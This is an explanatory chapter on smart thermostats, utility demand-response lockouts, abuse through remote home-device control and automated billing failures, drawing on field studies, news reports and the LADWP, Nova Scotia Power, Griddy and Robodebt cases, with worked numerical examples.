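Complaints about learning thermostats also appear in *When Smart Devices Are Stupid*, for which He, Martinez and colleagues surveyed 72 owners of smart devices in July 2018. They recruited the owners on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One woman wrote that her husband liked "to keep the house like a fridge", while she wanted to afford the electricity, so she kept changing what their Nest had learned. Another participant wrote that a friend's family often played with their thermostat, which then changed the temperature to follow a pattern that, according to the friend, did not exist.

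The most common complaint was about connection failures and power cuts, which had frustrated 25 owners (34.7 per cent), some of whom had to set up their devices again afterwards. Fifty-nine owners (82 per cent) had never written a rule or program for their devices, usually because they were inexperienced with programming, and some feared breaking something. Seven owners had written individual rules but nothing more complex. None reported difficulty, although one found IFTTT too limited for what she wanted from her robot vacuum cleaner.

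Seven people are too few to show that rules are easy to write. Even if a third of all rule-writers had trouble, a random group of seven would include none of them about 6 per cent of the time. The seven also reported their own success, and participants in Zhang and colleagues' simulator often misunderstood rules without realising it.

The survey has wider limits, most of which He and colleagues acknowledge. It used a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach), and three quarters of them were between 18 and 34. Nobody checked their memories against device records. Respondents were asked specifically about outages, learning features and rules, which helped them remember but also steered them towards those subjects. The percentages therefore describe only these 72 people, and the survey is more useful as a collection of ways devices annoy their owners than as a measure of how often they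 do.

### Smart thermostats in 1,385 homes

Field experiments give firmer evidence, at least about energy. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) analyses two experiments in northern and central California, for which 1,385 households volunteered. A lottery assigned about half of them to receive a free, professionally installed Honeywell smart thermostat, and the rest kept their existing one. The data cover 18 months from July 2012 and include more than 16 million hourly readings of electricity use and almost 700,000 daily readings of gas use.

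Owners of the Honeywell model programmed its schedule themselves, whereas the Nest inferred one from people's adjustments. Honeywell owners could also change the temperature from a phone or computer. To encourage thrift, the thermostat showed them how their settings compared with those of similar households.

Installers fitted the thermostat in only 73 per cent of the homes that won the lottery, because some owners declined and some heating systems were unsuitable. Brandon and colleagues used the random lottery result to estimate the thermostat's effect in the homes that received it, because comparing homes with and without it would have mixed its effect with the habits of people who chose to accept it.

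| | Saving that engineers predicted | Measured change in use | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.3% | −0.09% | −3.9% to +3.7% |
| Gas | 4.0% | +1.70% | −2.2% to +5.6% |

The ranges are calculated from the study's published standard errors. The gas result is the stronger evidence against the predicted saving, because its range excludes that saving. The electricity range includes it, although Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed model rejects the prediction. Both ranges exclude a large reduction in a household's total energy use. Manufacturers advertise savings of 10 to 23 per cent, but only on heating and cooling, so their figures are not directly comparable with these totals.

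Records from 372 of the new thermostats suggest that manual overrides were the reason. Almost every household programmed its thermostat, half of them on the day of installation, and typical schedules agreed with government advice on saving energy. But people overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer, and with a phone beside the bed they no longer had to get up to do it.

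The predictions also assumed an unrealistic starting point. The simplest engineering studies compare a perfectly programmed smart thermostat with an old one that stays at the same temperature all day, but many people turn an old thermostat down at night. An example with assumed thermostat settings and an outdoor temperature of 5 °C shows the effect of both assumptions. The heat a house needs is roughly proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, multiplied by the number of hours.

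| Thermostat | Hours at each temperature | Degree-hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Old, never adjusted | 24 at 20 °C | 360 |
| Old, turned down at night | 16 at 20 °C, 8 at 17 °C | 336 |
| Smart, schedule followed | 8 at 20 °C, 16 at 17 °C | 312 |
| Smart, schedule overridden | 6 at 23 °C, 2 at 20 °C, 16 at 17 °C | 330 |

An engineer who compares the first and third rows will predict a saving of 13 per cent, but a family that moves from the second row to the fourth will save less than 2 per cent.

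In the experiments, households that used their schedules as the engineers had assumed consumed 8 to 19 per cent less gas than the control group, but saved no electricity. Brandon and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people who choose thrifty settings may be thrifty in other ways. Nobody could observe the temperature settings in homes that kept their old thermostats, so the study cannot show whether the new device made people adjust the temperature more often. Overriding is a plausible explanation for the missing savings, but the experiments did not test it.

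The smart thermostats did seem to help on 18 days when the power company asked customers to save electricity. Homes with them used 4.0 per cent less on those days. But the study found no such effect during 173 hourly alerts from the state's grid operator. It also examined many hours, days and weather conditions, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance.

Brandon and colleagues cite other trials, published between 2016 and 2018, that found savings of roughly 1 to 6 per cent. They consider these trials clearer and better than most industry studies. The trials counted everyone encouraged to install a smart thermostat, including people who never did, so enthusiastic owners could not distort the result. However, they relied on weekly or monthly energy totals, which make it harder to allow for changes in the weather. Differences between the devices may also matter. Some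 newer thermostats use the location of the owners' phones to tell when a house is empty. This avoids mistaking a house for empty when someone is sitting still at a desk, but it fails when somebody goes out and leaves a phone behind.

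## Thermostats that answer to more than one party

A thermostat can make somebody at home miserable even when it follows correct instructions from people entitled to give them, because those people want different things. Relatives in the same house who disagree about the temperature can give a learning thermostat conflicting settings to learn from. An internet connection also lets people and companies elsewhere change the setting.

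### One thermostat, several principals

The thermostat in a rented house can serve five parties. The tenant wants to be comfortable. The landlord may pay for the heating and want a lower bill, or want to keep the pipes from freezing while the tenant is away. The account holder, whose login controls the thermostat through an app, could be either of them or somebody who moved out last year. The vendor can change settings through its servers, and the power company may have paid for the right to change them on hot afternoons.

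Owning a thermostat does not determine who controls it. Xcel Energy, an American power company, gave some Minnesota customers free thermostats but kept ownership of them for two years. The terms, which date from 2019 or earlier, also required customers to try to restrict other people's access to the thermostat, but did not specify whether that included their families.

Software usually gives control to whoever has the login. To join Xcel Energy's scheme for adjusting thermostats, a customer needs the device's login and the email address or phone number on the electricity account, according to the company's *Program FAQs*. These checks help show that the right customer is enrolling, but nobody asks the other people in the house.

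### How demand response works

Supply and demand on a power grid must always match. O'Connor (2026), in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that excess demand can damage equipment and cause prolonged blackouts. To prevent this in an emergency, companies may impose rolling blackouts, cutting off one area after another, usually for a short time. Demand response, in which a power company adjusts customers' devices to cut electricity use at peak times, can make such blackouts less likely. With air conditioners, it typically works like this:

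1. A customer enrols through an app or website and accepts the terms.
2. The company offers a reward. Xcel gives Colorado customers a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year. A Texas scheme enters its customers in a sweepstake for up to $5,000 towards their bills.
3. When the grid needs relief, the power company notifies the thermostat's vendor or a contractor. In Google's version, Google's servers then change the setpoint on the customer's Nest.
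4. Some schemes cool the house in advance. Xcel lowers the setpoint of certain models by 2 °F for two hours.
5. The setpoint then rises above its usual level. In Colorado in 2020, it rose by 4 °F (about 2 °C) for four or six hours.
6. A customer who is too hot can normally override the change by adjusting the thermostat, though Google warns that this may forfeit the reward.

If the usual setpoint were 74 °F, the thermostat would hold 72 °F from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. and 78 °F from 3 p.m. to 7 p.m. The air conditioner would do some of its cooling early and then run less while demand was highest.

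### Texas, June 2021

In mid-June 2021, the operator of Texas's grid asked residents to save electricity, and some people noticed that their thermostats had changed without anyone touching them. Karen Rogers's family home in Galveston became uncomfortably hot, and she found in an activity log that the utility had started a "saving event", according to KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021). In another home, a mother and her daughters, one of them three months old, woke from a nap sweating. The house had reached 78 °F (about 26 °C), and the mother got a phone alert soon after they woke, KSDK reported.

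The contractor EnergyHub ran the scheme for power companies, including CenterPoint Energy. CenterPoint told KPRC 2 that it had carried out one of its two yearly tests from 2 to 5 p.m. on Wednesday 16 June. The event in the sleeping family's home also lasted three hours, so they may have overheated because of a test. Neither company said how many homes were involved.

The television presenter Tucker Carlson said power companies had raised the temperature in people's homes "without their permission". Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, rated this false because customers had to accept the terms and EnergyHub confirmed their enrolment in the scheme by email. However, one family whose thermostat was adjusted while they slept had received it with a home security package a few years earlier, and Mulder could not establish why they did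 not know about the scheme. The scheme also had three names, depending on the brand of thermostat, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Carlson was wrong about the people who enrolled, but other members of their households may never have agreed.

Rogers doubted that the event had saved energy, because her air conditioner had to work hard afterwards to cool the house. Even if the air conditioner used no less electricity over the whole day, the scheme could still have helped, since its purpose is to move demand away from the peak.

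### Colorado, August 2022

On 30 August 2022, Xcel locked the thermostats of everyone in its Colorado scheme, AC Rewards, for several hours. The scheme had 22,190 participants, about 1.5 per cent of the company's customers in the state, according to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*. Participants had been able to override every earlier change in the scheme's six years.

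Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79 °F, with a message about an "energy emergency". He told Denver7 that he had not known this could happen (*Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy air conditioner use. He said that customers had chosen to join the program and agreed to give up some control.

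Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). A properly working air conditioner set to 79 °F should not let a house get that hot. The company may have raised each setpoint by a fixed amount. If somebody had left the thermostat at 84 °F while at work, a 4 °F increase would have raised it to 88 °F, and the lock would have kept it there when they came home. Some air conditioners may also have been too weak for the weather.

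Guidehouse's *AC Rewards Program Evaluation* (2021), which Xcel commissioned, had warned about high setpoints and suggested that the company consider a temperature threshold for events if it did not already have one. In April 2022, Xcel promised to analyze setpoints and thresholds further.

### The report of August 2026

In a video that circulated in August 2026, a Colorado woman said her thermostat was at 79 °F and displayed the warning "You are not allowed to lower your thermostat set point" because the grid was under stress. KLIF identified the program as AC Rewards (*Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?*, 2026). The Daily Dot could not verify her account (*Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC*, 2026).

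The scheme's terms do allow locks, at least in Minnesota. Customers there can leave "Voluntary Events" at any time, but not "Mandatory Events". Xcel may order a mandatory event only under a Level 2 alert, which means that a power supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected needs, and it must notify customers by email. The terms contain no exception for illness or a dangerously hot house.

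Colorado's terms may differ, but Xcel's website also said in 2022 that system emergencies could trigger events customers could not override. If the same rules applied in 2026, the lock the woman described was allowed in an emergency but not on an ordinary hot day. The Daily Dot's report does not mention a Level 2 alert.

The advertising gives a different impression. Xcel Energy, which serves Colorado, promises customers on an undated enrolment page that they can "opt out of any event, any time". The page does not mention emergencies. Google told Xcel customers with Nest thermostats that "you will always remain in control". A customer who believed these promises would reasonably be surprised to find the thermostat locked.

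### What a lock adds

Adjusting thermostats can save a useful amount of electricity. CPS Energy in San Antonio told Mulder that it could cut demand by 128 megawatts, as much as some small power plants produce, by adjusting 150,000 thermostats. That is about 0.85 kilowatts per thermostat. Brattle (2022) estimated through modelling that a portfolio of demand response schemes for Xcel in Colorado could reduce peak demand by 600 to 800 megawatts.

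The benefit of a lock depends on how many people would otherwise override the change. Guidehouse surveyed customers after three events in 2020 and found that only 44 per cent knew an event had happened. Of those, 44 per cent said they had opted out, or about 20 per cent of all respondents if nobody opted out without knowing about the event. During an emergency, publicity and a higher temperature might raise that share.

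The table estimates the power saved by Colorado's 22,190 participants, assuming that each has one thermostat and that each thermostat that stays in the event saves 0.85 kilowatts. The last column shows how many homes a company would have to black out to save as much, assuming each home uses 3 kilowatts.

| Policy | Saving | Equivalent blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Lock every thermostat | 18.9 MW | 6,300 homes |
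| Lock, but exempt 5% of homes | 18.0 MW | 6,000 homes |
| No lock, and 20% override | 15.1 MW | 5,000 homes |
| No lock, and 44% override | 10.6 MW | 3,500 homes |

On these assumptions, a lock spares between 1,300 and 2,800 additional homes from a blackout. That is a serious argument for the lock, because a blackout shuts off air conditioning altogether, as well as refrigerators and medical equipment, and affects people who never joined a scheme or received a payment. But exempting one home in 20 would lose only a twentieth of the saving, so preventing blackouts doesn't justify refusing exemptions to people whom heat could seriously harm.

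Exceptions would be practical. Xcel already uses a medical enrolment to decide which Colorado customers qualify for battery rebates, according to CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out*. That list would miss a healthy newborn, whose parents had no reason to register. An automatic limit that let the thermostat leave the event whenever the room passed, say, 82 °F would cover more people. But in an extreme heatwave, many homes might pass the limit together, just when the grid most needed the saving.

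A power company can also ask customers to adjust their thermostats instead of doing it for them. In August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked Colorado customers to set their thermostats to at least 78 °F from 3 to 10 p.m. Such an appeal would save as much as the 2022 lock if about 1.5 per cent of all customers each saved as much as a participating household. The company cannot know in advance whether enough customers will comply, so an appeal is a poor substitute for a lock when supplies are about to run out.

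### Domestic abuse through home devices

People can also use remote control of home devices to abuse others. In 2018, callers to domestic violence helplines and shelters described devices that seemed to act on their own, according to *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, a New York Times investigation by Bowles. One woman's air conditioner switched off after she turned it on. Another woman's front door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there.

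The investigation drew on more than 30 interviews with victims, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. According to the Benton Institute's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, abusers used ordinary phone apps to control devices, including thermostats, lights, locks and speakers, sometimes to watch or listen to their victims and sometimes to frighten them. Some continued after moving out.

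Suppose a man moves out of the home he shared with his partner but still holds the account for the front-door lock. He enters a new code in the app, the vendor's server checks his login, and the lock accepts the change. His former partner comes home, tries yesterday's code and cannot get in. The lock did what its account holder ordered, so an engineer who examined it would find no bug, false reading or break-in. The designers assumed that the account holder would act in the interests of the people living there.

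Because the devices work correctly, victims have trouble convincing others that anything is wrong. Privacy International's *Internet of Things provides new tools for domestic abusers* notes that people often do not take victims' complaints seriously, and that victims may come to think they are imagining the problem. Lawyers were struggling to word restraining orders to cover these devices. Removing a device can provoke violence and further isolate the victim, according to Privacy International's *Internet of Things provides new vector for domestic abuse*. Through her research at University College London, Leonie Tanczer has worked with several partner organisations to produce guidance for people who support victims.

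The interviews show how this abuse works but not how common it is. Some press examples are hypothetical. Pelletiere (2018), in *Tech torment*, asks readers to imagine a thermostat rising to 100 °F but does not say this happened to a particular person.

### Overrides, visibility and consent

A vendor has to decide whose instructions a thermostat follows when two parties disagree. One simple rule is to let a person at the thermostat override anyone controlling it remotely. This would have helped Talarico and the woman whose air conditioner kept switching off. But it would also let a tenant turn off the heating before a winter holiday, even if the landlord was trying to keep the pipes from freezing, and it would not help someone who lives with an abuser.

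Temperature limits avoid some of these conflicts. The vendor could prevent remote users from setting an occupied home outside a safe range, while still letting a landlord set a minimum that protects the pipes. Some demand response schemes already have limits. Roepel (2026), in *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat*, reports that customers in a Maryland scheme choose how warm their homes may get. Seattle City Light's *TempWise Pilot* allowed changes of at most 3 °F for three hours, and customers could opt out "at any time, for any reason". Temperature limits would do little to stop an abuser from unsettling someone with small changes every night.

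People also need to see who changed the setting. Participants in the Colorado evaluation wanted to know "who is controlling their thermostat and when", and some could not distinguish Xcel's events from adjustments made by the thermostat's own energy-saving feature. Guessing from the temperature is unreliable. When Guidehouse surveyed 83 customers on a day without an event, 13 said there had been one.

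Rogers could find out what had happened in Galveston because she could see an activity log. A partner without the login may have no such record. The thermostat's screen could show anyone in the room the source of the latest remote change, for example "Raised by Xcel Energy until 7 p.m." or "Changed from Sam's phone at 3.12 a.m." It should not keep a similar record of changes people make by hand, because an abuser could use it to monitor them.

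People can remain enrolled long after they have forgotten agreeing to it. One scheme that EnergyHub administers allows automatic re-enrolment each season under whatever terms then apply, and automatically enrols additional thermostats at the same address. Leaving can also cost money. According to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019), a customer who left within 12 months lost the $75 joining credit.

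A company could ask customers to renew their consent before each summer, but many would ignore the message. Removing those who didn't reply would lose people who were happy to take part, while keeping them would mean the message did little for people who had forgotten about the scheme. The company could instead keep them in ordinary events, which they can override, and lock only the thermostats of customers who had expressly agreed to this that year. If we assume that 40 per cent did not reply and that a fifth of them overrode an emergency event, the company would lose 8 per cent of the saving from a full lock.

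## Automated billing errors and how they turn into debts

A power company can cause trouble for a household through its billing software as well as through the thermostat. Several programs are usually used to calculate what the household owes, and an error in one can pass through the rest until the customer has an overdue debt and the company threatens to cut off the power.

### From the meter to the debt collector

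The table follows a typical bill. A tariff is the list of prices and discounts that turns units of electricity into money.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading | A worker misreads the meter, or the office loses contact with it | A customer who compares the bill with the meter |
| Estimation | The estimate assumes a full house when the house is empty | The customer, or the company after the next real reading |
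| Plausibility check | The limits reject good readings or accept bad ones | Staff notice a long queue, but nobody notices a bad reading that passes |
| Tariff | The program applies the wrong price or omits a discount | The few customers who check the price list |
| Bill | The bill goes out late or to the wrong address | The customer, perhaps only when a reminder comes |
| Automatic payment | The bank pays the wrong amount | A customer who checks the account, after the money has gone |
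| Debt collection | The company pursues money that nobody owes | The customer, who may be about to lose power |

The California State Auditor's *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power* (2015) describes how one large utility handled the first three steps. Its system compared each new reading with the customer's earlier ones. If the difference was too large, an employee had to approve the reading. If the employee rejected it or had no time to look, the system could estimate the customer's use instead. It based the estimate on the same period of the previous year or, failing that, on the previous bill, and finally on an average for similar customers. After three estimated bills in a row, it generally stopped billing until somebody fixed the problem.

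Utilities correct estimates after the next real reading, but the correction may not undo all of the harm. Suppose that electricity costs 15 cents a unit for the first 500 units each month and 25 cents after that, and that a family uses exactly 500 units in each of two months. It should pay $150. If the company estimates 300 units for the first month and puts the missing 200 on the second bill, the family pays $45 and then $125, or $170 in total. The company has charged for the right number of units, but it has put some of them in the wrong month. (These prices and quantities are assumptions.)

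Automatic payment removes the customer's chance to object before paying. In June 2024, a contractor for San Diego's IT department was supposed to apply federal Covid relief credits to customers' utility accounts. Instead, the city took money from the bank accounts of about 690 customers (City of San Diego, 2024).

Each program accepts the previous program's output because it cannot check it. The tariff program multiplies a figure, such as 742 units, by a price. Checking that figure would require the meter, the customer's history and some knowledge of the household. Dividing the work this way is sensible, because no company could send out hundreds of thousands of bills a month if every program repeated the work of the others. But the record of how the figure was obtained is usually lost along the way. The collection program checks only whether a payment has arrived, so it sends the same reminder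 whether the bill was based on a guess or a careful reading.

The plausibility check is therefore often the company's last chance to catch a bad reading, and its limits involve the same trade-off as a voice assistant's wake-word threshold. Los Angeles issues about 840,000 bills a month. If narrow limits flagged 15 per cent of them and each took an employee five minutes, the work would take 10,500 hours, or about 70 full-time employees. Wide limits that flagged 1 per cent would need only five people, but would let more errors through. (The percentages and the five minutes are assumptions.)

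### The Los Angeles billing system of 2013

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, a city-owned utility serving about 3.8 million residents and businesses, replaced its 40-year-old billing system in September 2013 despite repeated warnings. Almost two years earlier, a quality consultant had rated the project as needing "immediate attention", and it never rated the project even "fair" after that. Two weeks before the launch, the department had not met the 87 conditions it had set for going ahead.

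One condition was that the system have no defects of the most severe kind, those that stop a critical function and have no workaround. On 14 August the department was tracking 82 of these. By 29 August it still classed 21 as most severe, had downgraded 18 and had apparently closed the other 43. The day before the launch, its records showed none. By October, staff were again tracking 12 of the 21. An analyst told the auditors that, as the launch approached, the department had adopted a stricter definition of a severe defect to meet the condition. The chief information officer said that the department had agreed on workarounds. A consulting firm later found that the department had tested only one of its 21 billing cycles.

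The former general manager defended the decision by telling the city council that "you simply have to go live to know" how a system works. Tests do always miss some customers' circumstances, but a utility can learn the same thing by starting with a small group of customers, just as a thermostat maker can release an update in stages. The department also argued that its old system had become too fragile to keep. The auditors thought its governing board should at least have been able to ask whether the old system could last another six to twelve months.

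After the launch, the plausibility check made the bills less accurate. The department had set the check's limits too narrow, so the system flagged many readings for employees to verify. When employees could not keep up, the department sent estimated bills instead. Wrongly configured meters and inefficient new routes for meter readers added to the backlog. In September 2013 the department issued 137,516 estimated bills, 15.6 per cent of the total and about three times its target. Some estimates used an average for all homes or all businesses in the city, which was too high for many customers and too low for others. The department later switched to averages for each area.

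Nobody knows how many bills were wrong. The department told the auditors that it did not count inaccurate bills because it did not knowingly send them out. It didn't count unjustified disconnection notices either. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former New York Lawyer Sentenced to Nearly 3 Years in Prison* puts the number of customers with inflated or otherwise inaccurate bills at "hundreds of thousands", while the Los Angeles Times' *DWP owes L.A. customers $67.5 million because of rampant overbilling* (2016) puts the number who paid too much at "tens of thousands". In a news release, LADWP (2017) announced letters to about 2.4 million accounts that might have had errors. That figure is an upper limit on the number affected, because it includes every account the utility had to examine.

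Customers who telephoned in the first three months waited an average of 24 minutes, against a target of three. The department found that it could shorten the queue by pursuing fewer debts, because people who receive a collection notice tend to call. In September 2014 it raised the minimum debt for pursuing a business from $250 to $10,000. The number of businesses entering collection fell from 2,660 on one day to seven over the next two days. This spared both people who had received wrong bills and those who simply had not paid. By November 2014 customers owed more than $681 million, $245 million more than before the launch.

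LADWP agreed to repay every overcharge, a total it put at about $67.5 million. Most of the refunds corrected miscalculated late charges, and some were for less than a dollar. A court approved the settlement in July 2017, and in 2020 the utility told the California State Auditor that it had issued the refunds and credits (*Report 2014-105 Recommendation 3 Responses*).

The settlement was corrupt. Paul Paradis, a lawyer for the city, was also secretly behind the customers' lawsuit, which enabled the city to settle on favourable terms. He took a kickback of nearly $2.2 million and was sentenced to 33 months in prison. He also ghostwrote a report that the settlement's independent monitor was supposed to have written, which gave customers reason to question the monitor's independence. The city blamed PricewaterhouseCoopers, the firm that had installed the billing system, but the firm denied that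 the system was faulty, according to the Daily Journal. In 2019 the city moved to drop its lawsuit against the firm, as Smith (2019) reported in *L.A. Drops Lawsuit Over DWP Billing Errors. Now Ratepayers Could Owe Millions*.

### Estimated bills in Nova Scotia

Smart meters send their readings to the company automatically, which should make most estimates unnecessary. According to the South Asian Daily, Nova Scotia Power, the main electricity company in that Canadian province, estimated only 0.54 per cent of its bills before April 2025. In June the share was over 80 per cent.

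On 25 April, Nova Scotia Power discovered that intruders had broken into its computers. The damaged systems included the one that collects readings from smart meters, the company told the provincial regulator (Nova Scotia Power, 2025). The meters continued to record electricity use correctly, but the company could no longer "talk to" them, according to its director of customer care, quoted in CP24's *We will fix it* (2025). Its fallback was to estimate electricity use, which was reasonable for a few days, but it continued to do so for months.

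Some results were absurd. One customer's bill listed 13,367 kilowatt-hours of use for September 2025, compared with 343 a year earlier. He would have had to run about twelve electric kettles day and night all month to use that much. The company has not explained how the figure passed any checks it made. A comparison with the previous September would have caught the error.

A second error affected many more people. The company's system divided the year into "warm" and "cold" months, and November was the first cold one. Officials said this caused a sudden jump in estimated use, although real use rises gradually through the autumn, according to FIPA's *N.S. utility says billing issues will be fixed in March*. Suppose that a house uses 900 kilowatt-hours in November and an average of 1,500 over the cold months. An estimate of 1,500 may be right for the season as a whole and still overcharge the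 family by two thirds in November, when the bill is due. (The 900 and 1,500 are assumptions.)

In December 2025, the province's premier asked the regulator to investigate whether the estimates were fair and legal. He also raised the possibility that the company was knowingly overcharging, which it denied. Nova Scotia Power (2026) told the regulator that it had hired 100 people to read meters in person, and that about half of its meters were communicating with the billing system again by mid-January 2026. Global News reported that nearly 8 per cent of customers were behind on their payments that winter, twice the usual share. Some may have been unable to pay, and others may have refused to pay for electricity they had not used.

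The company charged no interest or penalties on these disputed amounts and let customers spread what they owed over later bills. Late fees were to resume on 1 October 2026, after a public hearing before the regulator in August.

### Griddy and the Texas freeze

A correct bill can also ruin a customer financially. Griddy, a Texas electricity retailer, charged its customers $9.99 a month and passed on the wholesale price of power, which changed every few minutes. In ordinary weather this was often cheaper than a fixed price, and customers could save more by running their washing machines when power was cheap.

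In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment across Texas. The state's regulator ordered the wholesale price to its legal maximum of $9 per kilowatt-hour, where it stayed for most of four days. Griddy's software passed this price on to customers. If a household with electric heating used 60 kilowatt-hours a day, it would have owed $2,160 for the four days. At an assumed fixed price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same electricity would have cost about $29. Many customers owed thousands of dollars, and Griddy charged their cards automatically.

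The billing program and its input were both correct, but the product was based on the assumption that high prices would be brief and that people could use less electricity until prices fell. In a freezing house with electric heating, using much less was dangerous. Before the worst of the storm, Griddy urged its customers to switch to another retailer, but many could not find one that would take them in time.

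A limit on each day's charge would have protected Griddy's customers, but someone would have had to pay the difference, because Griddy paid as much for the power as it charged them. The company could have insured itself and charged a higher monthly fee, which would have made it more like its fixed-price competitors. A cheaper safeguard would have been to stop taking payments automatically once a bill reached several times its usual size. This would have left people with money for food and repairs while the state decided who should bear the cost, though it would not have reduced their debt.

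Disputing the arithmetic would not have helped customers, so relief had to come from outside the billing system. The grid operator removed Griddy from the market, the company went bankrupt in March 2021, and an agreement with the state's attorney general released customers from about $29 million in unpaid bills. Texas has since banned plans like Griddy's for households.

### Robodebt

The most serious case of an automated calculation turning into debts was Robodebt, a process Australia's government used between about July 2015 and November 2019 to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The government asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The average demand was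 about A$4,100.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided each total evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had declared. This works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly declaring zero income.

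| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

The annual total is right, but averaging moves half of it into the months without work. The person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in total, when they actually earned nothing in that period. The alleged debt is smaller because benefits fall by only part of what a person earns. Assuming each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the apparent overpayment would be A$425 a fortnight, and the demand would be for A$5,525.

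The tax figures and the division were correct, so a programmer who tested the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The error was in the rule, which assumed that people earned a steady income. The judge who approved the first settlement said it should have been "obvious" that many people on benefits do not, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). Their work is often casual or part-time, which made them especially unlikely to fit the assumption.

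When the comparison suggested an overpayment, the recipient had to supply enough information to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If they did not, the government recorded a debt and could recover the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

This treated silence as confirmation, and silence is even weaker evidence than the "right" that Alexa picked up in Portland. Suppose 30 per cent of recipients ignore the letter, whether or not they owe money, because they have moved house, lost their payslips or are too ill or frightened to respond. Nobody can then tell from their silence whether the debt is real.

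### The Royal Commission and the settlements

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal soon sent to the Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission concluded that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

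The Commission found that by the beginning of 2017 the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. The scheme continued for almost three more years. During this time, tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but each ruling cancelled only the debt of the person who had appealed, and the government kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

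The first settlement, in June 2021, provided A$112 million in compensation. Journalists reported its value as A$1.2 billion because they also counted refunds and cancelled debts. The judge was not convinced at the time that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never obtained, and two members of the class action sought to reopen the case.

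On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court set aside the 2021 orders and approved a second settlement, which provides up to A$475 million in additional compensation. The new claim alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Because the parties settled, no trial decided whether the allegation was true, but the judge thought the case was especially strong for the years after 2017. He called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and said that many documented deaths were connected to its demands. Some people bereaved by these deaths can now claim for psychiatric illness.

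Garbutt-Young writes in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. Those who repaid money they had never owed can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Others can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone who wants more must submit evidence for an individual assessment. The administrators expect to finish paying those claims in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. One claimant objected that people in severe hardship at the time, who had been the least able to see a doctor or keep records, now had to prove their harm.

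### The cost of contesting a wrong bill

A computer can issue another wrong bill for a few cents or less. The person who receives it may need hours to get it corrected. Contesting is worth the trouble in purely financial terms only when

p × D > c

where D is the amount in dispute, p the chance of winning and c the cost of the attempt, including the person's time. In Los Angeles, most refunds would be under $10, according to Edwards (2015), in *Statement by LADWP General Manager Marcie Edwards Regarding Settlement*, which describes an earlier and smaller version of the agreement. A customer who waited the average 24 minutes and talked for ten would spend 34 minutes on the call. If an hour of that person's time is worth $20, the call costs about $11, so even a customer who was certain to recover $10 would do better to pay.

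Small billing errors can persist on a large scale, and complaints are a poor measure of them. Suppose a company sends 100,000 bills, 2 per cent of them overcharge by $50, and a better check would cost 50 cents a bill. The check would cost $50,000 and save customers $100,000. But if only a quarter of the overcharged customers complain and get a refund, the company keeps $75,000 by not checking. This can happen without the company intending it, because its staff have a reason to look for undercharges, which reduce its revenue, but rely on customers to find overcharges.

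People have more reason to contest a large demand, but it may be harder to fight. Katherine Prygodicz, after whom the Robodebt case is named, twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. Someone contesting a demand that size may need old records, legal help and the confidence to argue with a government whose payments they rely on for groceries. Some people pay because they assume that a computer must be right.

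Class actions solve part of the problem by combining claims that nobody would bring alone. Seattle City Light (2021), for example, announced a $3.5 million settlement with customers who said it had improperly billed them using estimates. But lawsuits are slow and expensive to run. Administering the new Robodebt payments may cost up to A$60 million, or about A$480 for each person who registered.

Stopping a doubtful figure before it becomes a debt costs less than correcting it afterward. A billing system could give a reading a label such as "estimated" or "disputed" and keep that label through every later step, and the collection program could skip any labelled amount. Customers would still pay the undisputed part of the bill. Some people would raise false disputes to delay payment, and other customers would bear part of that cost, as the unpaid bills in Los Angeles suggest. A time limit would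 discourage this if it also applied to the company, so that a charge lapsed unless the company produced a real reading or other evidence within, say, 60 days.

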